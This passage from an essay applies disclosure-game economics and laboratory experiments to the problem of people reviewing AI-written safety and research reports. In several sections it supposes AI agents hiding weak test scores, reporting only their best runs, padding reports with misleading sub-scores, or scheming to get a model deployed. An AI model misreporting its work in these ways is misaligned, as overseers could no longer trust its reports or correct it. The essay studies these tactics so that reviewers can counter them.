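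### Which equilibrium to expect

A reviewer can try to resolve this by committing in advance to accept only precise reports. In the example, this raises the average payoff from zero to 0.08 without hurting good senders. The commitment matters most at the start, before senders have adapted. If they currently say "at least 0.4", which implies an average of 0.7, rejecting their reports means giving up work that is good on average, and a reviewer under pressure would be tempted to accept it. Once senders have adapted, vague reports come only from those below 0.6, and the reviewer would reject them even without a commitment.

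A small change in the senders' behavior could have the same effect. Shaofei Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, uses an idea from Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017), who assume that senders tell the whole truth whenever it is among their best options. In their setting, where the receiver's response varies smoothly with belief, this lets the receiver do as well as if they had committed to a policy in advance. The same tie-breaking rule would separate senders in the approval example. The sender with a 0.9 and everyone else above 0.6 would prove their values, and "at least 0.2" would no longer win approval. Training an AI system to disclose everything when it has nothing to lose seems much easier than training it to disclose against its interests.

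Economists disagree about whether receivers can count on the equilibrium that is best for them. Gieczewski and Titova (2026), in *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, object that some of these equilibria depend on an arbitrary reading of silence. In their example, a centrist incumbent knows whether a left-wing or a right-wing challenger would be better for the voter. The voter slightly prefers the better challenger to the incumbent, but prefers the incumbent to a guess between the two challengers. The voter could force the truth out by treating silence as evidence for, say, the left-wing challenger. But the incumbent has the same reason to stay silent in both cases, and could point this out and ask the voter to draw no conclusion. Gieczewski and Titova rule out equilibria that a group of sender types could upset with a credible announcement like this one, so the only equilibrium left in the example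 is the one where the incumbent stays silent.

Bertomeu and colleagues apply a similar test to disclosure costs, and full disclosure fails it whenever an equilibrium with some silence also exists. But Gieczewski and Titova also find that their own test does not rule out the outcomes produced by Hart, Kremer and Perry's truthful tie-breaking. So the objection is strongest where every kind of sender has the same reason to be silent, and weaker where better evidence earns a better response. It may also be stronger for AI systems than for car dealers, since thousands of copies of one model could converge on the same way of reporting without communicating.

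### Deploying a model or holding it back

Deciding whether to deploy a model looks much like the approval example, with an AI system writing the safety assessment. Developers would presumably demand more than 0.6, which leaves less room for vagueness. If they required an expected safety score of 0.95 on the same scale, the vaguest "at least" claim that would win approval is "at least 0.9". Half the models approved on that basis would still fall short of 0.95, by at most 0.05.

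Adding an intermediate option, such as release to a few trusted customers, doesn't solve the problem. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, study a buyer who can buy nothing, a product, or the product with an add-on. The buyer wants the product if its expected quality is at least 0.5, and the add-on too if it is at least 0.75. Suppose the seller earns 1 from the bundle and 0.5 from the product alone. In the seller's best equilibrium, the seller groups some poor products, with qualities between 0.25 and about 0.31, with those above about 0.69. The average quality of this group is exactly 0.75, so the buyer takes the bundle for any product in it. The seller's average profit is 0.56, compared with 0.375 under full disclosure. As in the approval example, Shishkin and colleagues find that full disclosure is the receiver's best equilibrium but not the only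 one.

Developers have an advantage over Titova's judge because they also decide what to reward. Deployment may have only two outcomes, but an AI system's training score for its safety report can rise with every improvement in what the report proves. A system with evidence for 0.99 would then gain by showing it instead of reporting only "at least 0.9", and the pool would start to unravel from the top. This works only if the system cares more about its score than about whether the model is deployed, which reviewers can't assume if the system might be scheming.

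## 1986–2006: rival advocates and limited checking

Skeptical inference is hard for a receiver who is naive or who, like Grossman's house buyer, doesn't know what evidence is missing. Between 1986 and 2006, economists studied two ways to help such a receiver: adding a rival sender who wants the opposite decision, and setting rules for checking a small part of what a sender claims.

### Two advocates and a naive reviewer

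Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. They found that a receiver who reasons strategically, and knows the issues and what the parties want, may not need competition at all. For a receiver without that knowledge or sophistication, competition isn't generally enough, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

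Suppose an AI agent proposes a training method that scored 90, 80, 40, 30 and 10 on five logged tests, an average of 50. The reviewer doesn't know how many tests there were, and naively judges the method by the average of the scores they see. The agent wants a high estimate, so it shows only the 90 and the 80, and the reviewer estimates 85. Now suppose a second agent can quote the same log but wants a low estimate. It lowers the average to 60 by showing the 10, to 52.5 by adding the 30, and to 50 by adding the 40, so the reviewer reaches the right answer without being suspicious of either agent.

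This works for any set of scores. The first agent gains by showing any hidden score above the reviewer's estimate, and the second gains by showing any below it. They stop only when any scores still hidden equal the estimate and so wouldn't change it.

Suppose the receiver is about to make a different decision from the one they would make with full information. If two parties have directly opposed interests, one of them prefers the full-information decision and can get it by proving all the facts, so the receiver makes no mistaken decisions in equilibrium. The general argument requires that, for every possible mistake, someone knows the relevant facts, can prove them and gains from doing so. It doesn't require anyone to be honest, or the receiver to know which party wants what.

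Milgrom and Roberts found that competition can also work when the receiver wants to advance the parties' own welfare. For example, a manager might want to divide computing time between two teams to maximize their total benefit. Any inferior division leaves at least one team worse off than the best one would, so that team has a reason to speak up. A safety reviewer can't count on this, because the people a dangerous model might harm aren't among the senders.

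### Refuting a single number

The models discussed so far assume that advocates can prove every fact that helps them. Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, found that the receiver can infer the truth from surprisingly little proof when the receiver knows that the speakers' preferences conflict, because some speaker will always want to correct a mistaken inference.

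Lipman (2023), in *Hotelling Lectures*, gives an example with two lawyers arguing about damages. The plaintiff's lawyer wants a high award and the defendant's lawyer wants a low one. Only the defendant's lawyer has evidence, and it can prove only that the damages do not equal one particular figure. The plaintiff's lawyer names a figure first. If it is false, the defendant's lawyer can refute it and name another. The judge awards the first figure unless the defendant's lawyer refutes it, in which case the judge awards the second.

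Suppose the true damages are $60,000. If the plaintiff's lawyer asks for $90,000, the defendant's lawyer will refute that figure and propose zero, and the plaintiff will get nothing. Nobody can refute $60,000, and asking for less would only reduce the award. The plaintiff's lawyer therefore tells the truth, and the judge reaches the correct figure without knowing the lawyers' preferences or the range of possible damages. Lipman points out that this wouldn't work if both lawyers spoke at once, because the defendant's lawyer would have to choose which figure to refute before hearing the claim.

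The judge's rule is harsh on honest mistakes, though. A plaintiff's lawyer who is wrong by a single dollar loses the whole award, because the judge accepts the replacement figure without proof. Even good research contains small errors, so a similar rule there would let a critic overturn a sound conclusion by finding one wrong detail. Debate between AI systems also relies on an opponent to expose false claims, so it faces the same problem.

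### Checking one quality out of two

A reviewer with no rival advocate can still check some of what a speaker says. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, study a speaker who always wants the listener to say yes and a listener who can check only one of two facts. For instance, a job applicant describes their performance in two previous jobs, but the employer has time to interview only one former boss.

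Suppose an applicant's scores in two jobs are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the employer should hire anyone whose scores add up to at least 1. Half of all applicants qualify. If the employer can't check anything, every applicant will claim to qualify, and the employer will be wrong half the time whether they hire everyone or no one. Always checking the first job, and hiring if the score is at least 1/2, cuts the error rate to 1/4.

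The employer can do better by letting the applicant choose which job to check and setting a higher bar. Suppose the applicant has to show a score of at least z in one job, where z is between 1/2 and 1. If we plot the two scores on a square with sides of length 1, the mistakes form three right triangles:

- The employer wrongly rejects applicants whose scores are both below z but add up to at least 1. Their triangle has two sides of length 2z − 1, so its area is (2z − 1)²/2.
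- The employer wrongly hires applicants who have one score above z and another so low that the total is below 1. They form two triangles, each with two sides of length 1 − z, for a combined area of (1 − z)².

The error rate is therefore

error(z) = (2z − 1)²/2 + (1 − z)²

The error rate has slope 6z − 4, so it is smallest when the bar z is 2/3, where it equals 1/18 + 1/9 = 1/6. Glazer and Rubinstein get the same bar and error rate. With a bar of 1/2 the error rate is 1/4, so letting the applicant choose reduces errors only if the employer also raises the bar.

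The bar has to be higher because applicants show their better score. Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, use this to derive the 2/3 in another way. If the better score is t, the other could be anything from 0 to t, and the chance that it is at least 1 − t is

(2t − 1)/t

The chance that the applicant is qualified is more than one half only if t is above 2/3. An applicant who shows a 0.6 has only a one in three chance of being qualified. If the employer had picked the job at random and found the same 0.6, the chance would have been 60 percent.

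So the employer doesn't have to commit to the rule in advance, because once they have seen the score, they would want to hire above 2/3 and reject below it anyway. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that the same holds for the best rule in every finite problem of this kind with a yes-or-no decision. They also give an example with three possible decisions in which the listener would want to break the best rule after hearing the evidence. A reviewer who can also choose a limited release may therefore need to commit.

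No other rule gets the error rate below 1/6. Consider three applicants with scores of (0.6, 0.6), (0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6), of whom only the first is qualified. Whichever job the employer checks for the first applicant, one of the unqualified applicants has the same score in that job and could tell the same story. So the employer's chances of making a mistake on each of the three applicants must add up to at least 1. Glazer and Rubinstein show that trios like this fill enough of the square of possible scores to make the overall error rate at least 1/6.

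### Spot checks and fixed groups

Checking at random doesn't help the employer, but it helps in some other problems. Suppose there are three facts, each equally likely to be favorable or unfavorable, and the listener wants to say yes if at least two are favorable. Glazer and Rubinstein's best rule is to ask the speaker to name two favorable facts and then check one of them at random. A speaker with two or three favorable facts always passes, and a speaker with only one passes half the time. The listener is wrong in 3/16 of cases, compared with 1/4 under the best rule without randomness. The speaker has to commit to both facts without knowing which one the listener will check. Reviewers can do the same with a research report, as long as the AI agent has to state its claims before it learns which ones they will check.

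If the speaker chooses which evidence to present, randomness no longer helps the listener, but restricting which combinations of evidence count can. In the 2006 paper's example, there are five facts, and the speaker can present only two. The listener wants to say yes if at least three are favorable. Accepting any two favorable facts leads to a mistake in the 10 of 32 possible cases where exactly two are favorable. The listener can do better by dividing the facts into a group of three and a group of two, and accepting only two favorable facts from the same group. A speaker with at least three favorable facts must have two in the same group, so every speaker who should be accepted can still persuade the listener. Only four of the ten cases with exactly two favorable facts have both in the same group, so the number of mistakes drops to four.

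For problems with two facts, Glazer and Rubinstein show that the best rule leaves the listener wrong at most a third of the time, whatever the facts are and however likely each case is. This is somewhat reassuring about very limited checking, but the guarantee doesn't cover research reports that depend on hundreds of facts.

### When rivals leave something out

In the example with five test scores, the second agent has the same access to the log as the first. If neither agent can prove the score of 10, or neither notices it, the reviewer estimates 60 instead of 50. Two copies of one model could easily overlook the same flaw. If the second agent also wants the method approved, the estimate goes back up to 85. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that, outside the favorable cases, the receiver needs both competition and sophisticated skepticism.

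Ordinary business competition often isn't this kind of opposition, because a firm wants its rival's customers but may not be able to prove anything about its rival's product. Ispano and Schwardmann (2016), in *Competitive pricing and quality disclosure to cursed consumers*, find that competition doesn't necessarily protect consumers who infer too little from a firm's silence. According to *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating*, if proof is costly, adding senders can even leave the receiver worse off, because each may disclose less when it expects the others to disclose more.

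Senders can also withhold more when they report jointly. Lipman describes work by Onuchic and Ramos (2023) on teams whose members each want their own part to look good. Suppose two agents write a joint report that proves a score for each agent's part, and all scores from 0 to 1 are equally likely. If either agent can release the report alone, the usual unraveling occurs. If both must agree, there is an equilibrium in which each agent blocks the report whenever its own score is below about 0.38, and 62 percent of reports never come out. Reviewers can't tell who blocked a missing report, so they can't put all the blame on either agent.

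A rival can also change which projects an agent takes on. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Disclosure and Choice*, compare a safe project worth 4 with a gamble that is equally likely to be worth 6 or 0. The agent wants observers to think highly of its project, but they can't see which one it chose. Suppose they expect the safe project, and the agent gets proof of the outcome half the time. If the agent secretly gambles, it can show a 6 and hide a 0, so observers will value its project at 4.5 on average, although the gamble is worth only 3 on average. If a rival also gets proof half the time and reveals bad outcomes, that valuation drops to 3.5, and the agent does better with the safe project, which observers value at 4.

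But Ben-Porath and colleagues find that when the rival has better access to evidence than the agent, the agent becomes too cautious and avoids risky projects even if they are better on average. Choices are efficient only when both have equal access. Giving an AI critic far better tools than the AI researcher it criticizes could therefore push the researcher toward safe, unambitious work.

### Cross-examination

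A rival with no evidence of its own can still attack the other side's testimony through cross-examination. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi (2026) model when this helps and find that cross-examination alone makes judgments worse, although the legal scholar Wigmore called it the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth".

In their model, a plaintiff and a defendant each search for evidence and choose what to show the court. When the plaintiff shows favorable evidence and the defendant has none to counter it, the defendant's lawyer can question the plaintiff to try to make it look as if the plaintiff is hiding something. Plaintiffs who are hiding evidence are more likely to fail this questioning, but some honest ones fail too.

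The lawyer wants the plaintiff to fail, and so makes the questions as tough as they can be before a failure stops persuading the court. At that point, a failure leaves the court exactly undecided about who is right. The court then makes as many mistakes as it would have without the questioning, but some of them now hurt honest plaintiffs. Both sides also search less for evidence, because it is worth less to a plaintiff who may fail the questioning anyway, and the defendant can rely on the questioning instead of finding counterevidence.

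Redirect examination, in which the plaintiff's own lawyer asks follow-up questions, is the safeguard. It can rescue honest plaintiffs who failed because of how the other lawyer framed the questions, so the cross-examiner has to choose a test that will survive it. Fluet and Lanzi work through a numerical example:

| Procedure | Honest plaintiffs who fail | Plaintiffs hiding evidence who fail | Correct decisions |
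|---|---|---|---|
| No questioning | – | – | 76.8% |
| Cross-examination only | 44.0% | 84.9% | 73.7% |
| Cross-examination and redirect | 4.8% | 54.5% | 77.4% |

The gain from using both cross-examination and redirect is small and not guaranteed. In a second example, where the available questions more often make a plaintiff look guilty, the court is right 71.7 percent of the time with cross-examination alone and 76.0 percent with redirect as well. Both figures are below the 76.8 percent it achieves with no questioning, because the threat of questioning still makes plaintiffs search less.

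Fluet and Lanzi find that a neutral judge who asked the questions, with the same limits on what the questions can reveal, would get the same result as the two lawyers together. Reviewers who have one AI system criticize another's research could therefore either let the author reply or question the author themselves. They would also have to monitor how much evidence the author collects, since in the first example the plaintiff's chance of finding any falls from 86 to 79 percent under cross-examination alone and recovers only to 84 percent with redirect.

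## 1989–2025: do people treat silence as bad news?

Rival advocates and cross-examiners are mainly useful when receivers are not suspicious enough of silence. In the late 1980s, economists began testing whether people make this mistake, and the first results were encouraging.

### Laboratory markets

Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989), in *Theories and Tests of "Blind Bidding" in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, ran laboratory markets in which sellers knew more about an item's quality than buyers did. A seller could reveal the quality or offer the item "blind". The theory that buyers assume the worst about blind items predicted behavior well, but behavior converged on that prediction only gradually.

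King and Wallin (1991) ran similar experiments with investors who bid for an asset. In *Voluntary Disclosures When Seller's Level of Information Is Unknown*, they also tested what happens when investors can't be sure that the seller has any information. The theory predicts that some sellers will then stay silent, and the results broadly fit it.

Ueeda (2001), in *Does manager voluntarily disclose private information?*, reviewed the early experiments. All but one reported general support for full disclosure, but Ueeda found this support hard to see in some of the results and so ran another 16 markets, each with one seller and three buyers. Sellers usually disclosed everything. When the rules let them lie, they tended to exaggerate, but buyers recognized this and lowered their bids.

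These markets helped buyers learn to treat silence as bad news. Ueeda's buyers bid over many periods, and the winner earned the item's value minus the bid, so anyone who won by bidding too much when the seller stayed silent lost money. Someone who buys a house or reviews a research report gets far less practice.

### Salad dressing and restaurant grades

Silence is much more common outside the laboratory. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) studied salad dressing before and after the United States made nutrition labels compulsory. Before the law, low-fat dressings already had labels, but most of the higher-fat ones didn't. The fattiest dressings lost market share after the change, which suggests that shoppers hadn't been taking a missing label as a sign of a lot of fat. If they had, the new labels should have made little difference to them.

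Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied the hygiene grade cards that Los Angeles County introduced for restaurant windows in 1998. Inspection scores improved, and customers started to respond to differences in hygiene. According to Jin and colleagues, most restaurants don't post their grades unless they have to, even where the city sends them a scorecard.

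Film studios sometimes keep a film from critics until it opens. In *To Review or Not to Review?*, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) found that studios do this with their weaker films, and that audiences don't seem to fully take this into account.

It is hard to tell from cases like these why unraveling fails, because printing labels costs money, some customers may not care about fat or hygiene, and others may not know that a grade exists. Laboratory experiments can rule out these explanations one by one.

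### Guessing a secret number

Jin and colleagues did this with the five-quality game, in an experiment that first circulated in 2015 and appeared in a journal in 2021. At a Harvard Business School laboratory, 324 people played 45 rounds each, in anonymous pairs that changed from round to round. A computer drew a secret number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and showed it to the sender, who could either report it truthfully or say nothing. The receiver then guessed the number, in steps of one half. If the secret number was b and the guess was a, the two players earned

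receiver: 110 − 20 · |b − a|^1.4

sender: 110 − 20 · (5 − a)^1.4

in an experimental currency that they exchanged for dollars at the end. The players saw the payoffs in a table, so nobody had to work with the formulas. Receivers did best with accurate guesses, and senders did best with high ones whatever the number was.

Disclosure was free, every sender had proof, and everyone knew which way senders wanted to push. The design therefore met every condition for unraveling except perhaps the last, that the receiver draws the inference. The experiment had three versions. In the first, players kept the same role throughout and got no feedback after each round. In the second, roles changed at random, again without feedback. In the third, roles changed and players learned the secret number and the guess after every round.

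| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1s disclosed | 11.0% | 10.7% | 11.2% |
| 2s disclosed | 42.0% | 42.6% | 50.2% |
| 3s disclosed | 81.8% | 77.9% | 84.8% |
| 4s disclosed | 94.5% | 92.6% | 95.6% |
| 5s disclosed | 96.8% | 92.9% | 94.9% |
| Average hidden number | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

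Senders with a 4 or a 5 nearly always disclosed it. Without feedback, though, more than half of those with a 2 kept quiet, and so did about one in five of those with a 3. Receivers did treat silence as bad news, since they guessed well below 3, the average of all the numbers. But their guesses were still about half a point too high, whereas Milgrom's proof assumes that receivers make no mistakes on average.

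The error persisted at higher stakes. When some players made one more decision for ten times the usual payoff, receivers lost about the same share of their possible earnings as before. Receivers also guessed too high after silence when there were ten possible numbers instead of five. They guessed 3.42 on average, when the true average was 2.62.

### Why silence paid

A sender should hide any number lower than what receivers will guess if the sender stays silent. Without feedback, receivers guessed about 2.25 when a sender was silent, so senders did better to hide a 2 and report a 3. The gain from hiding a 2 was small, partly because receivers guessed slightly high, 2.2 on average, when a sender reported a 2.

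Senders seem to have understood this, including many people who looked naive as receivers. When Jin and colleagues asked senders what receivers had guessed after silence, their answers were close to the truth, and over 85 percent of their decisions were consistent with those answers. Receivers were much less accurate about senders. They thought senders had disclosed only 27 to 32 percent of 2s, when the true figure was between 42 and 50 percent, so they believed that silence hid more 2s and 3s than it did.

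It doesn't take many lenient receivers to keep evidence hidden. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a share n of receivers always read silence as the average, 1/2. The rest correctly read it as t/2, where t is the quality below which senders stay silent. A sender who can't tell which kind of receiver they face, and whose quality is exactly t, must do equally well either way:

t = n · 1/2 + (1 − n) · t/2, so t = n/(1 + n)

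If one reviewer in five doesn't treat silence as bad news, the worst sixth of the scores stay hidden from all five. The other four will correctly estimate the average hidden score, but they can't tell a score of 0.15 from a score of 0.01.

Always guessing 1 after silence wouldn't have been ideal in the experiment either. In the fixed-role sessions, only about half of the hidden numbers were 1s, and the best guess with these payoffs was 1.5. Assuming the worst is accurate only once senders expect it, so a reviewer who adopts this rule will judge some of the first reports too harshly.

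### What feedback changed

Receivers improved a lot when they got feedback after every round. Those who learned that they had guessed too high lowered their next guess. In the last 15 rounds, receivers' guesses after silence averaged 1.50, and the hidden numbers averaged 1.46. In the sessions with fixed roles and no feedback, guesses at that stage still averaged 2.18, while the true average was 1.59, so the error was no smaller than at the start.

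Jin and colleagues describe the feedback sessions as converging on full unraveling. That description is fair for the receivers, but senders still hid a third of their 2s in the last five rounds.

Less direct help, such as playing both roles without feedback, didn't make people more skeptical. After round 45, the players in the sessions with changing roles saw how often senders had reported and withheld each number, and then played five more rounds. Their guesses after silence didn't fall and, if anything, rose slightly. The researchers had written in an earlier summary for VoxEU, an economic policy website, that this kind of information improved guesses, but the result didn't hold up in the 2018 revision of their paper. Jin and colleagues limit their published conclusion about overly trusting receivers to situations without repeated feedback.

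Reviewers of AI research are mostly in that situation. If an agent leaves out a weak result and the reviewer approves the report, nobody tells the reviewer what the result was. Where a server logs every score, developers could provide this feedback by looking up the missing scores for a sample of reports and showing them to the reviewer right after each decision. The experiment suggests that a periodic summary of how often agents hide bad scores would be a poor substitute.

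### Hiding one fact out of two

Most research reports contain more than one result, and a report that gives some results and omits others might look more suspicious than one that gives none. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, tested this with 120 students at the University of Maryland. Half played a version of the secret-number game with fixed roles and no feedback. The other half played with two independent numbers. The sender could disclose both, either one, or neither, and the receiver guessed each separately. Each person played 50 rounds, each with a randomly chosen partner.

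Senders disclosed more when they had two numbers. The share of 2s they revealed rose from 29 to 51 percent, and the share of all numbers from 57 to 65 percent. They revealed just one number in 37 percent of rounds, usually hiding the lower one.

Senders expected receivers to be more suspicious of a hidden number when the other number was shown. On average, they thought receivers would guess 1.75 in that case and 1.97 when both were hidden. Receivers' guesses for a hidden number actually averaged 2.58, higher than the 2.25 in the one-number game. When receivers could see the other number, they guessed about 2.6 on average, although the hidden numbers in those cases averaged only 1.83. Farina and Leccese conclude that receivers treated the same sender's two decisions as unrelated.

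Senders therefore disclosed more low numbers than was good for them, because they mistakenly expected receivers to treat silence as bad news. Human researchers may likewise be more honest than they need to be because they overestimate how carefully others read their work. An AI system trained on reviewers' marks would probably soon unlearn this mistake if leaving out the weakest of several results earned it better marks.

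Reviewers could replace their own judgment with a fixed rule, such as counting every missing score as zero. *Privacy Concerns, Voluntary Disclosure of Information, and Unraveling* (Benndorf, Kübler and Normann, 2015) provides some evidence on this from an experiment in which a computer played the receiver, so the receiver couldn't be naive. Farina and Leccese point out that unraveling was still incomplete, so part of the failure comes from senders who don't disclose even when it would benefit them. This is less of a worry for AI agents if the rule also determines their training scores.

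### True but hard to read

Requiring scores to be reported doesn't help if the reviewer misreads them. In *Complex Disclosure* (2022), Jin, Luca and Martin required senders to report their information truthfully but let them choose how complicated to make the report. Senders chose a complicated report more than half the time, and they benefited because receivers made systematic mistakes in working out what those reports meant.

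In principle, a skeptical receiver could treat a needlessly complicated report like a vague one and assume the worst. A customer who can't add up a page of figures in the time available would then assume the lowest plausible total. But customers who think they have added the figures up correctly won't see any reason to be suspicious.

Suppose an AI agent has tested a training method on 100 safety problems and the method failed 30 of them. The agent could report a score of 70, or it could report 12 sub-scores for categories of different sizes, with the small, high-scoring categories at the top. Every figure would match the log, but a reviewer who averaged the sub-scores without weighting them could easily conclude that the method had scored 80. Reviewers can prevent this with little effort by specifying in advance the one number they want and how to calculate it. This is harder for a long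 argument, because a reviewer may not be able to say beforehand what a simple version would look like.

### Fluency in place of proof

The people in these experiments saw a bare number or an empty space, but reviewers of AI output see well-written text, which can seem trustworthy whether or not it proves anything. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) argues that this gives AI companies the wrong incentives. The paper takes verifiable disclosure by an AI system to mean output that makes the answer easier for users to check. Companies make money from subscriptions and usage, so if confident, fluent and flattering answers keep users coming back, companies gain more from those than from answers that are easy to check.

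Part of the difficulty is that an AI system's answer is both the product and the main evidence of its quality, whereas the furnace salesman's chart is separate from the furnace. Hila expects users who care mostly about the volume of output to judge answers by how confident and fluent they sound, accept them by default and discover errors late. Hila expects users who care about accuracy to check more, at least when the stakes are high.

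Even careful users may stop checking AI output. Hila models the choice between checking it and simply accepting it as a prisoner's dilemma. Two research teams that build on each other's results could face this problem. Each saves time and does better by skipping its checks, whatever the other does, but if both skip them, errors spread through the work of both and leave them worse off than if both had checked. As more people stop checking, those who continue fall behind, and Hila thinks many of them will stop too. Audits, penalties and rules that require a record of each claim's source can change this by making unchecked work less rewarding.

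Hila's argument is theoretical, with no data on how many users behave this way, and professional reviewers presumably check more than the average subscriber does. Still, the laboratory results make the argument hard to dismiss. Jin and colleagues' receivers had money at stake, knew exactly what senders wanted and had only one number to consider, yet they judged silent senders too favorably. A reviewer with a polished 40-page report has many more reasons to feel satisfied and may not notice that anything is missing.

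## Selected evidence: theory from 1981, experiments to 2026

A report can mislead even a reader who checks every figure in it. Suppose an AI agent tests a training method 50 times, with scores that vary by chance, and reports only the best run. The run is real and anyone can reproduce it, but a reviewer who takes it as typical will overrate the method. This is selection, or showing only the most favorable items from a larger pool of true evidence. It is harder to notice than concealment, or showing less evidence than one could, because a report with the expected number of good results has no obvious gap.

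### The best K of N

Milgrom's 1981 paper also analyzes a version of the persuasion game in which the salesman has N pieces of data but the buyer can take in only K of them. Better products tend to produce more favorable data. Milgrom proved that this game has an equilibrium in which the salesman shows the K most favorable pieces.

The buyer then assumes that any evidence left out is no better than the worst piece shown. If a salesman can report at most three scores and shows 90, 85 and 80, the buyer takes the rest to be 80 or lower. If he showed a 70 instead of the 80, the buyer would think less of the third score and of all the missing ones. If he showed only two scores, the buyer would assume the worst about all the others.

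A skeptical buyer is therefore right on average, as in the game without a limit. But the salesman can't prove what the other N − K pieces were, so the buyer can't learn everything, no matter how suspicious they are.

Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, work out how much the receiver learns when the sender has N results and can show K of them. They measure informativeness by the correlation between the truth and the receiver's response, so 0 means the receiver learns nothing and 1 means everything. Informativeness rises with K for a given N, but for a given K it eventually falls to zero as N grows, provided there are finitely many kinds of result and even a bad product can produce the best kind by luck. A sender with enough results will then have K of the best kind to show, whatever the product is like.

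### Two urns

Their experiment uses two urns, one red and one yellow, that contain balls marked with letters:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red urn | 45% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Yellow urn | 10% | 20% | 25% | 45% |

A computer picks one of the urns, each with equal probability. The sender sees which urn it is and wants the receiver to think it is red. The sender also gets N balls, drawn at random with replacement, and can show K of them.

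Suppose K is 1. If N is also 1 and the receiver sees an A, the chance that the urn is red is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or 82 percent. With more balls to choose from, the sender shows an A whenever there is at least one among the N. The probability of this is 1 − 0.55^N for the red urn and 1 − 0.9^N for the yellow one, so

P(red | an A) = (1 − 0.55^N) / [(1 − 0.55^N) + (1 − 0.9^N)]

With ten balls, a sender with the red urn has an A to show 99.7 percent of the time, and a sender with the yellow urn has one 65 percent of the time. The chance of red drops to about 60 percent. With 50 balls, both senders almost always have an A, and seeing one tells the receiver next to nothing. The same calculation for K = 3 gives the chance of red after three As:

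| Balls to choose from | Chance of red after one A (K = 1) | Chance of red after three As (K = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| N = K | 82% | 99% |
| N = 10 | 60% | 93% |
| N = 50 | 50.1% | 53% |

Three As are much stronger evidence than one when the sender had ten balls, but only slightly stronger when the sender had 50.

### When some choice helps

Letting the sender choose among a few balls can make the evidence better. Suppose the receiver sees one ball and must say which urn it came from. If the ball is drawn at random, the best rule is to say "red" for an A or a B, and the receiver is wrong 30 percent of the time. If the sender picks the best of three balls, the best rule is to say "red" only for an A, and the error rate falls to 22 percent. The rate rises to 33 percent when the sender picks from ten balls, and to almost 50 percent with 50 balls.

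Letting senders choose which draw to show helps at first because not showing an A becomes more informative. Three draws from the red urn include an A 83 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for the yellow urn, so a sender who shows something else probably has the yellow urn. With many more draws, senders with the yellow urn usually find an A too.

Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, found that limiting a sender's freedom to choose what to show can make disclosure more informative. In the urn example, the receiver does best by letting the sender choose from three or four balls. Such a limit is useful only if the receiver can enforce it.

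For some kinds of data, more selection always helps the reviewer. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares the highest results from a larger sample with the same number of random ones, where each result is the true value plus random error. The highest results are biased upward, but a reviewer who knows how large the sample was can correct for that, so the comparison depends on how much error remains after the correction.

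If the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, the best of ten scores is 1.54 too high on average, but its standard deviation is only 0.59. Once the reviewer subtracts the 1.54, the best score is more accurate than a random one. If the errors follow an exponential distribution, which produces more extreme high values, the best score is less accurate than a random one. Its standard deviation rises from 1 to about 1.24 for the best of ten, and Di Tillio and colleagues showed in a 2017 version of the paper that selection always hurts the reviewer when errors are exponential. They also showed that, with normal errors, the best of an unlimited number of scores would reveal the truth, although accuracy improves extremely slowly as the number of scores grows.

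This differs from the urn result, where informativeness falls to zero, because normally distributed scores have no maximum. In the urn experiment, an A is the best possible ball, and the yellow urn contains some. Many safety tests are more like the urns, because they end in a pass or a fail or have a top score of 100. A weak method could get the top result by luck if the agent tried it often enough.

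The reviewer's standards matter too. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) models a medical trial in which each result takes one of two values. An evaluator who needs strong evidence before accepting a treatment loses when the researcher runs several experiments and chooses which to report. The same evaluator can gain when the researcher uses private knowledge of patients' health to decide who gets the treatment, because this can remove some of the noise from the comparison. In a laboratory test of the model, reported in a paper with the same title, researchers behaved as predicted but evaluators didn't.

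### An experiment with 414 students

Farina and colleagues ran the urn game in 2023 with 414 students at Columbia University and New York University. The game had six versions, with K equal to 1 or 3 and N equal to K, 10 or 50, and everyone knew both numbers. Each student played 30 rounds of one version as either a sender or a receiver, with a randomly chosen partner each round. The receiver guessed the probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers did best by stating what they believed. After every round, both players saw the urn's color and all the balls the sender could have shown.

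These results are from the last 15 rounds:

| | K = 1, N = 1 | K = 1, N = 10 | K = 1, N = 50 | K = 3, N = 3 | K = 3, N = 10 | K = 3, N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balls shown, as a share of K | 66% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 95% | 97% |
| Predicted informativeness | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.22 |
| Informativeness of what senders showed | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
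| Informativeness after receivers' mistakes | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Average overestimate by receivers, in percentage points | 6.6 | 11.7 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 12.1 |

The third row shows how much an ideal receiver who knew how senders usually behaved could have learned. The fourth row uses receivers' actual guesses.

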